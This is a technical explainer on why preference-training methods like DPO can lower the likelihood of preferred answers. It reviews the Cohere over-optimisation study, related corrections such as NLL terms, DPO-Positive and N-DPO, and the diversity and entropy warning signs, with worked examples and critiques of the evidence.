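# Likelihood over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms

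## How preference training can make preferred answers less likely

Likelihood over-optimisation is a problem that can arise with direct alignment algorithms (DAAs), which train a language model directly on judgements about which of two answers is better. Training raises the probability of the better answers, or widens the gap in probability between them and the worse ones, and past a certain point the model's own answers deteriorate. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, after experiments at the AI company Cohere. A related, older puzzle is that DAAs often make the better answers less likely, yet the model frequently improves anyway.

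A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer of 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a log-likelihood of −50. Shi and colleagues report the average per token, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare.

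The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, as judged by human raters or another model. Training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. A frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model, is used to measure how far the trained model has drifted. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which can be estimated by sampling many answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge.

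The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise its answers' scores minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the language model close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

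### The DPO, IPO and hinge losses

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the reward model. For any reward function *r*, the model that solves the RLHF problem best gives each answer its reference probability times exp(*r*/β), divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log *Z*. The standard Bradley–Terry model of human choice makes the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. *Z* depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

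$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the dispreferred one. π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. The quantity β·log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward of an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The margin is the log-likelihood of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one, and Δ is how much the margin has grown since the start of training.

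The DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows, with no point at which it stops. Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) partly for that reason. By the account in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they saw that dropping the separate reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so that DPO can drift towards a model that always gives the same answer. Their loss is a square:

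$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\tau\,\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero at Δ = 1/(2τ) and penalises overshooting this target as much as falling short of it by the same amount.

The third loss comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, it has two parts:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max\left(0,\ \gamma - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) + \alpha \log\left(1 + \exp\left(1 - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

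The first part depends on the plain margin, without the reference. Once the margin reaches γ, which the Cohere experiments set to 1, this part is zero and no longer affects training. The second part, weighted by α, is a regulariser that shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the reference. It is the only term in the three losses that depends on the preferred answer by itself.

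Suppose the reference model gives both answers a log-likelihood of −50, with β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and γ = 1. One training run moves the preferred answer to −45 and the dispreferred answer to −55, so the preferred answer becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Another run moves them to −70 and −80, which makes both answers less likely but leaves the same gap of 10 between them.

| Term | Before training (−50, −50) | After (−45, −55) | After (−70, −80) |
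|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| IPO | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, first part | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge regulariser, before weighting by α | 1.31 | 0.02 | 21.0 |

In the second run, the preferred answer becomes about 485 million times less likely, yet the DPO and IPO losses are the same as in the first run. Both losses constrain only the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, which is 10 in each run. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about IPO, whose loss keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities near the reference's ratio but leaves each probability free. Switching between such losses may also matter less than the number of published variants suggests. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned a range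 of DAAs under one protocol and found that the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse.

### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss permits the probabilities of both answers to fall, and this can happen because both depend on the same model parameters. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the dispreferred answer's down, which is the intuition Rafailov and colleagues gave for how DPO works. If the two answers resemble each other, the downward push also lowers the preferred answer's probability, and this effect can outweigh the upward push.

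The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so if the pair's total probability falls, other answers become more likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with a model that can give only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain one judgement, that B is better than A. If training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, the model ranks the pair correctly, but C, which no rater saw, rises to 0.7. Im and colleagues attribute this to the constant *Z* cancelling, which leaves nothing in the loss to fix the pair's total probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a related explanation, that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty for drift covered only the answers in the dataset.

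Whether this does harm depends on what C is. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred answers' probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

One experiment tested for this effect in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, three small models were trained by DPO on one random prompt at a time, and the results were averaged over ten such runs. When Yes was preferred over No, the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to Yes dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This changed the model's answer little, because other spellings of "yes", in lower case or with a leading space, took its place.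 When No was preferred over Never, the probability of No in OLMo-1B dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most, so the model became more likely to agree even though both answers in the training pair expressed disagreement.

One explanation is geometric. A model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more likely as the model's internal state aligns with that vector. When DPO trains a model to prefer "No" over "Never", each step moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes what the two vectors share, and the remainder can point mostly in directions largely unrelated to "No", which makes tokens with unrelated or even opposite meanings more likely.

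For longer answers, the model's internal states at each token also matter, and Razin and colleagues used them to derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, one adds up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, measures how strongly the two sums align, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the preferred answers fell, without exception, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the warning sign, was not a useful predictor of these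 changes.

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A refusal was preferred to a compliant answer, and if both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, as in the No-over-Never example. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only aim of this training, so a trade-off against helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

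Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates further, which suggests that the pairs themselves are at least part of the problem. But the filter has to discard most of the data, because refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that the discarded pairs may still hold useful comparisons, and they propose a different kind of update for them.

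Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction-following in many systems, so the displacement there may often be benign. Im and colleagues supply a possible reason. They measured how far DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's training answers. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically fell by about 10. A few outliers account for a large part of the drop in an answer's likelihood, and the rest of the answer may be nearly as probable as before.

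### The case for keeping preferred answers likely

In 2024 several teams treated the falling likelihood as a defect and built in a correction. Pal and colleagues put theirs inside the DPO loss. Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to Δ, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives as

$$-\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

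The penalty is zero if the preferred answer is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and otherwise equals the shortfall. In the example above, it leaves the first run's loss at 0.313 and raises the second's to 1.313, which is higher than the loss before training.

The more common correction is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, −log π_θ(*y_w*|*x*), multiplied by a coefficient and added to the preference loss. This term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss applied to the preferred answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets minimising the combined loss as minimising the DPO loss, which widens the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected answers, while keeping the preferred answers' average log-likelihood above some floor.

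The best evidence for adding the NLL term comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. One round of plain DPO on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, while the same round with the NLL term raised it to 73.1%. The log-likelihood of the correct solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose with the NLL term, and the margin between correct and wrong solutions widened in both cases. Supervised training on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, perhaps because it made the wrong solutions likelier as well. So the model needed both training on correct solutions and the contrast with wrong ones. Pang and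 colleagues say only that the rising likelihood "may help explain" the gain, and that caution seems right. Their preferred answers had also been checked for correctness, so there was much more reason to imitate them than answers that a rater only mildly preferred.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this problem in a large commercial model. The likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers both dropped steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the preferred answer was of high quality. With long training the model overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. The preference data came from models other than the reference, so Nvidia added a supervised term on the preferred answers to keep the model from moving far from those data. Because this term teaches the model whatever the preferred answers contain, Nvidia used a reward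 model, where no ground truth was available, to select examples whose preferred answers were good in themselves.

Meta added an NLL term for more practical reasons. For Llama 3, the family that includes Llama 3.1, it used DPO with β at 0.1 and an NLL coefficient of 0.2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term made training more stable by preserving the desired format and keeping the log-probability of preferred answers from falling. Meta also excluded special formatting tokens from the loss. These tokens occur in both preferred and rejected answers, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. The developers suspected that this conflict caused models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

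The practice continued into 2025, when *Every FLOP Counts* added an NLL term to the training of the Ling models for much the same purpose. According to the analysis of the combined loss in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), however, a coefficient large enough to correct DPO's fault fully also makes the NLL term dominate the update. The model then learns mostly by imitating the preferred answers, and the comparison with the worse ones contributes little.

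Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current edition September 2026) that developers of leading models still use DAAs extensively because the algorithms are simple, although reinforcement learning does slightly better in most comparisons. Lambert expects the rise of reasoning models, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning, to draw further investment to reinforcement learning.

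The corrections all rest on the assumption that a model should keep its preferred answers likely. Shi and colleagues, whose experiments include the NLL term, asked whether a model needs a high likelihood for the preferred answers, or a wide margin over the dispreferred ones, to answer well.

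## Whether higher likelihood means better answers

Shi and colleagues found that higher likelihood does not reliably mean better answers. Their best models gave the preferred answers a middling likelihood, and models with a higher likelihood or a wider margin often answered worse. The five researchers, from University College London and Cohere, published the paper in October 2024. On 18 July 2025 they presented it as a workshop poster, rather than a main-conference paper, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*. The workshop published no proceedings, and its organisers told reviewers in the *Call for Papers* (2025) that they leaned towards accepting work without glaring technical flaws or ethical concerns.

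The experiments used two sizes of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The preference data consisted of 62,600 training pairs from UltraFeedback and more than 100,000 from a private set. The team tried six hyperparameter settings (values fixed before training, such as β) for each of the DPO, IPO and hinge losses. Each run made one pass through the data, with measurements every 500 steps.

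To measure quality, they had the models answer 433 private prompts. One prompt asks for a description of a house for sale, in 100 to 150 words, that would appeal to young families, so many quite different answers could be good. A reward model that Cohere has not released scored each answer, along with a competing model's answer to the same prompt. The win probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores:

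$$P_{\text{win}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{model}}) - r(x, y_{\text{competitor}})\big)$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The first version of the paper printed the difference with its sign reversed, which would favour the worse answer. The second version corrects the sign.

### The best runs lie in the middle

Likelihood was not a good guide to quality, because win probability did not keep rising with it. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between the two with 24.42% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 25.78% less for the 35B model. The choice of competitor made little difference, as raising the likelihood of preferred answers also brought no consistent improvement against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet or two Llama 3 models.

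A quadratic can never fit the same data worse than a straight line, which is a special case of it, so its better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The bend is probably real, though. Judging by the paper's correlation statistics, the plots contain about 100 points for the 7B model and 50 for the 35B model. With that many independent points, a useless extra parameter would typically cut squared error by only 1 or 2%. Points from the same run are not independent, which weakens this argument somewhat. But a quadratic also beats a line if quality levels off and never falls, so the better fit alone does not establish a peak. Shi and colleagues call the relation a scaling law, but the fit does not establish that either, because a scaling law should also predict the results of new runs.

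The evidence on margins is more direct. Win probability declined when the margin between the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred answers grew large, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. In a heatmap of win probability against the two likelihoods, the best runs often lay in the middle range. If widening the margin reliably improved answers, they would lie where preferred answers are most likely and dispreferred answers least likely.

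Length could also explain the peak, since reward models can favour long answers. Shi and colleagues therefore checked whether likelihood correlated with the number of tokens in the models' answers. The correlation was −0.114 for the 7B model (p = 0.266) and 0.198 for the 35B model (p = 0.173), neither statistically significant. This makes length a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The test detects only linear relations, so if answers were longest in the middle of the likelihood range, length could produce the peak even with a correlation near zero. The 35B sample is also small enough that the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45.

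The team then tested the NLL term, which other developers had added to keep preferred answers likely. They trained with DPO at three values of β, using four different weights for the NLL term at each value. Win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on likelihood, and the result could be worse when the term raised it. They concluded that the term can regulate likelihood but does not protect against over-optimisation.

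In the 35B experiments, runs with similar likelihoods also had similar win probabilities throughout training. The runs may simply have produced nearly identical models, which would get similar scores whether or not likelihood affects win probability. If the NLL term was too weak to change even the likelihood it acts on directly, it probably left the whole model almost unchanged.

### The exception for factual questions

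On factual recall, by contrast, Shi and colleagues' models scored better when they assigned higher likelihood to the preferred training answers. The tests used NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, and the models had no documents to consult.

Part of this trend may come from the scoring. The measure, F1, is twice the number of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. For the question of where Dakar is on the world map, the reference answer is "Senegal". A high-likelihood model answered with that one word and scored 2/2, or 100%. A medium-likelihood model explained that Dakar is the capital of Senegal, in West Africa, on the Atlantic coast. Its answer has 22 words once the scoring drops each "the", and only one of them matches, so it scored 2/23, or 8.7%. A correct 25-word answer about the number of Rings of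 Power in Tolkien's books also scored 8.7%, for the same reason.

To check for this, the team had GPT-4o judge whether each NaturalQuestions answer from the 7B model was correct, given the reference answer. The judge could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the score was the share of "Yes" replies. All scores rose, as expected from a judge that does not penalise extra words, but the trend remained, so short answers do not fully explain it.

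Shi and colleagues describe the pattern as better memorisation of facts, with some loss of diversity. The models with high likelihood may instead have changed less in training. DPO and IPO lowered the likelihood of preferred answers as training went on, so a model with high likelihood is often still close to its starting point and may have lost less of its earlier knowledge. Under either explanation, likelihood seems to be a better guide when a question has one right answer than when many answers would do. Mathematics, where the NLL term helped Pang and colleagues, may be similar.

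### What else changes along with likelihood

Each point in the paper's plots comes from a particular loss, hyperparameter setting and training step, and likelihood varies with all three. At step 500 of a DPO run, for example, the likelihood of the preferred answers is still high because the model has had little training, which may also be why its answers are mediocre. If quality improves at first and later declines as the model overfits, a plot of quality against likelihood will peak in the middle even if likelihood has no effect on quality, because likelihood mostly reflects how far training has gone.

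To isolate the effect of likelihood, an experiment would have to vary it while keeping the loss, the number of training steps and the drift from the reference model fixed. The NLL experiments come closest, because they change only the added NLL term and keep the rest of the training setup the same.

Despite this objection, the paper's finding that high likelihood does not guarantee good answers still holds, because counterexamples are enough to show it and the experiments provide many. The objection does count against the stronger idea that lowering the likelihood itself improves the answers.

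The results may also not hold for other models. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two, but they would not expect others to behave very differently, because most language models are standard transformers, the architecture that Command R shares with models such as Llama. However, models with much the same architecture can start preference training with very different behaviour and knowledge, which weakens this argument. Shi and colleagues add that one of their two datasets is public, which helps other teams repeat the training. But the 7B model, the reward model and the 433 prompts are closed, so nobody outside Cohere can repeat the full experiment.

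### How answers can improve as their likelihood falls

The outlier tokens that Im and colleagues found in Llama's answers are a possible explanation that does not depend on likelihood being good or bad in itself. Their paper from the main ICML conference in 2026 gives fuller figures for two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT. After DPO training, 4.9% of the tokens they examined in Mistral had fallen by more than 2 in log-probability, making each at least seven times less likely. These tokens account for about 68% of the net fall. In OLMo, 1.8% of tokens account for about the same share. Some concentration is inevitable because the researchers picked the outliers by the size of their fall, but these shares are large for so few tokens.

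At Mistral's averages, the log-likelihood of a 200-token answer would fall by about 59. Ten outlier tokens would account for about 40 of that, and the other 190 would each become only about 10% less likely. Many of the outliers carry little meaning. The most common in Mistral were full stops, line breaks and the word "the", and about a fifth of OLMo's were line breaks. A model that breaks its lines in different places doesn't necessarily write worse answers. But over a third of OLMo's outliers were content words, where a change could matter more.

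Im and colleagues argue that a few tokens fall so far because they were unlikely to begin with. Training follows the gradient of log *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. This equals the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so they argue that the least likely tokens dominate the update. However, the gradient of *p* shrinks along with *p*, so unlikely tokens get much stronger pushes than near-certain ones, but only up to a limit. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of log *p* with respect to the token's own score is 1 − *p*. That is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%, 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%, and just under 1 for one with a probability of one in ten million.

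The model rarely generates the outlier tokens, so lowering their probability further changes its output little. This would explain how answers can improve while their measured likelihood drops. A direct test would be to restore the probabilities of only these tokens and see whether the answers stayed as good.

### Holding the pair's total probability steady

Im and colleagues also propose a correction, N-DPO. It makes two changes to DPO. The first is to use length-normalised probabilities throughout. If an answer has *n* tokens, its length-normalised probability is the *n*th root of its probability, which is a kind of average probability per token. The second is to add a penalty:

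$$R = \lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mark length-normalised probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *R* is zero if the total probability of the two answers is the same as under the reference model, and it grows if that total rises or falls. The NLL term always pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer up.

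This penalty differs between the two training runs that had the same DPO loss in the earlier example. Suppose both answers have 50 tokens and start at a log-likelihood of −50. In the run that ends at −45 and −55, the total hardly changes, and the penalty before weighting by λ is about 0.00002. In the run that ends at −70 and −80, the penalty is 0.245.

The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared N-DPO with plain DPO, DPO plus an NLL term, and DPO-Positive. They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges each answer against one by GPT-4. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length. The number in brackets is how many points the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense changed from the starting model.

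| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |
| DPO with NLL term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |

The two methods designed to keep the likelihood of preferred answers high did worse than plain DPO on open-ended prompts with all three models. DPO-Positive's gains over the starting model were negligible at best. These results support the Cohere finding with different models and a different judge. Llama's collapse with the NLL term should be interpreted with some caution, though, because the paper gives two very different scores for that combination on the older AlpacaEval 1 (76.4% in the main text and 93.5% in the appendix).

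On the knowledge tests, the order is nearly reversed. DPO-Positive beat plain DPO on all three models, and adding the NLL term beat it on two. This pattern resembles the exception for factual questions in the Cohere experiments. The NLL term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points but lowered OLMo's by 4.9, so models with similar architectures can respond quite differently to the same correction.

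N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures with every model. The paper reports a gain of over 20% in Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score, but the scores in its table, 21.72 and 24.97, give about 15%. Length normalisation may explain much of the improvement. When Im and colleagues kept the normalisation and removed the penalty, the score fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. The penalty had mixed effects when they added it to SimPO, a variant of DPO that is already length-normalised and uses no reference model. OLMo's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 5.2 to 8.7, but its average on the knowledge tests fell by a further 4 points. Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, and its knowledge average rose.

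It is also unclear whether N-DPO works by keeping answers likely. With Llama, the likelihood of the preferred answers stayed roughly level during training. But in the other two models, the average token's likelihood fell further under N-DPO than under DPO, by 0.48 against 0.30 in Mistral and by 0.38 against 0.16 in OLMo. Mistral's outliers also became more extreme. Some of this may be due to the learning rate, which was about three times as high in the N-DPO runs. Still, N-DPO produced better answers than DPO in these two models even though it made the training answers less likely.

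## Output diversity and the two warning signs

If high likelihood does not guarantee good answers, a developer may accept that the likelihood of preferred answers falls during training, but needs to know when to stop. Shi and colleagues used the diversity of the model's output to look for the stopping point. They argue that a model that gives the training answers a slightly lower likelihood produces more varied output, which helps on new prompts until the variety begins to include words that people do not want. They proposed two warning signs that training has reached this stage: a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens and a fall in their total probability.

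### How the Cohere team measured diversity

Cross-input diversity compares a model's answers to different prompts. It counts the distinct *n*-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, across all the answers, and averages the results for *n* from 1 to 5. For example, "a bright family home" and "a bright modern home" contain six two-word runs between them, of which five are distinct. Long texts repeat themselves more, so the share of runs that are distinct would favour short answers. The team therefore used an adjusted version that divides the number of distinct runs by the number expected in random text of the same length.

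Per-input diversity is the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. The direct way to measure it is to sample many answers to each prompt, which is slow. Shi and colleagues used a cheaper stand-in, the top-k entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the *k* most likely next tokens. They set *k* to 10:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*H* is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, when the ten tokens are equally likely. The paper gives the maximum as 1, which would be correct for a base-10 logarithm. The base does not affect where a curve turns, but anyone reusing a particular entropy value would need to know which one applies.

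For all three losses, runs with lower likelihood tended to have higher cross-input diversity, with or without an added NLL term. Early in training, diversity and win probability rose together. Later, in the DPO and IPO runs, diversity kept rising while the answers got worse.

Distinct n-grams are a poor guide at that stage because a string of unrelated words would score higher than a sensible paragraph. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that diversity has little practical value without quality, and they measure it only among answers that pass a quality threshold. The late rise in the Cohere runs might well disappear under such a measure. The early rise does not show that diversity improves answers, since almost everything about a model changes in the first few hundred steps.

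### Whether preference training widens or narrows a model's answers

Most other research finds that alignment makes models' outputs less diverse. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. Each version of the model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and overall meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, although they contradicted one another about as often. The gap was much smaller when the researchers took one summary per post and compared summaries of different posts.

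Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered diversity further, even though it keeps the model closer to the more varied one from which RLHF started. They saw no meaningful differences on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and those answers were longer.

More recent work shows that alignment greatly reduces diversity on open-ended prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B before and after alignment and grouped answers with the same meaning. The original model gave an average of 8.13 different answers and the aligned model only 2.58, but the average score from a reward model rose from 1.28 to 7.62. When a user asks for a summer destination in the United States, an aligned model often names the same place repeatedly.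 The researchers attribute this repetition to lower next-token entropy. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and also found that alignment concentrates probability on fewer tokens early in an answer.

Different starting points may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the Cohere result that entropy rises early in DPO and IPO training. Llama-3-8B had no instruction training before alignment, whereas the Command R models already followed instructions. Alignment could greatly reduce a model's output diversity in its earlier stages, and DPO could then increase it slightly.

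The measures also differ, since a model could recommend the same destination every time and still use a rich vocabulary across 433 different prompts. Top-k entropy is closer to what repeated sampling measures, but it can be high only because the model has several ways to word the same answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from that of finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. So the Cohere results do not establish that DPO makes a model's answers to one prompt more varied. The team would have had to sample several answers per prompt to test that.

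### Entropy that rises and then falls

In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often turning at the same point as win probability. Shi and colleagues explain this by a change in which tokens the model favours. Suppose only four tokens are possible and the first is the one in the preferred answer.

| Stage | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 |
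| Preferred token has lost its lead | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| Another token has taken the lead | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 |

As the preferred token becomes less likely, probability shifts to the other tokens and entropy rises. If training continues after probability is evenly spread, another token becomes the most likely and entropy falls again. By this account, a rise in entropy is harmless, but a fall means that the model has begun to favour tokens that people would not choose.

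However, entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. The first and last rows have the same entropy, so a fall from 2 to 1.36 bits could also mean that the preferred token had regained its lead. Shi and colleagues rule this out because the likelihood of the preferred answers was still falling. But that likelihood is an average over many tokens, and Im and colleagues found that a few outliers account for much of its fall, so entropy could be falling elsewhere in the text.

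The paper also describes the entropy as that of the models' outputs. In text that a model writes itself, there is often no preferred token to overtake, because the answer has already diverged from the one in the training data. Answer length may also affect the entropy, because Yang found that the branching factor shrinks as an answer goes on, both before and after alignment. A model that wrote longer answers late in training could have a lower average entropy simply because they were longer. The Cohere team checked whether answer length was related to likelihood, but not whether it was related to entropy.

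Experiments in the paper's appendix give some support to falling entropy as a warning sign. With the 35B model and the private dataset, entropy in some DPO and IPO runs dropped clearly after 500 steps, and win probability declined with it. With the 7B model on the same data, runs with very low entropy did badly, but win probability improved when entropy began to rise again. The sign is more convincing because entropy and win probability rose together as well as fell together. The recovery also means that the first fall in entropy is not always the best time to stop training. The paper does not count how often the sign was right or gave a false alarm.

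### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a rival explanation for falling entropy, which they call the squeezing effect. The most likely token stays the same and becomes even more likely. This follows from the softmax function, which converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. When training pushes one token down, the gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

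Suppose training pushes down the last of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. One update with a step size of 1 on the scores changes them to about 0.84, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.02, and entropy drops from 1.36 to 0.86 bits. The two middle tokens become less likely even though the update targeted only the last one. Ren and Sutherland proved for a simple classifier that the token pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The effect is strongest when the token pushed down was already unlikely. Such tokens are common in preference training because the dispreferred answers often come from people or other models and contain wording that the trained model would rarely use.

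Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to see whether language models behave this way. The preferred answers, the dispreferred ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. At every position in each preferred answer, the researchers also recorded the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the average log-likelihood of these sequences rose from −113 to −63. Much of the lost probability had apparently gone to tokens that were already likely, which are not necessarily good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models start to repeat phrases.

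The same mechanism could produce the initial rise in entropy. If training pushes down the leading token, the probabilities in the example become 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and entropy rises to 1.58 bits. After enough training, the dispreferred tokens are unlikely, and pushing them down further moves probability to the leading token. Entropy would then rise and fall without any preferred token losing its rank.

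Squeezing may also explain why the hinge runs in the main Cohere experiment showed no such reversal. The hinge loss stops pushing the dispreferred answer down once the margin reaches 1, whereas the DPO loss keeps pushing, but less hard as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this weakening is often insufficient when the dispreferred answer is already easy to reject. IPO also has a target margin, but when τ is small the margin may have to grow a lot to reach it. Shi and colleagues say only that the losses regularise the model differently.

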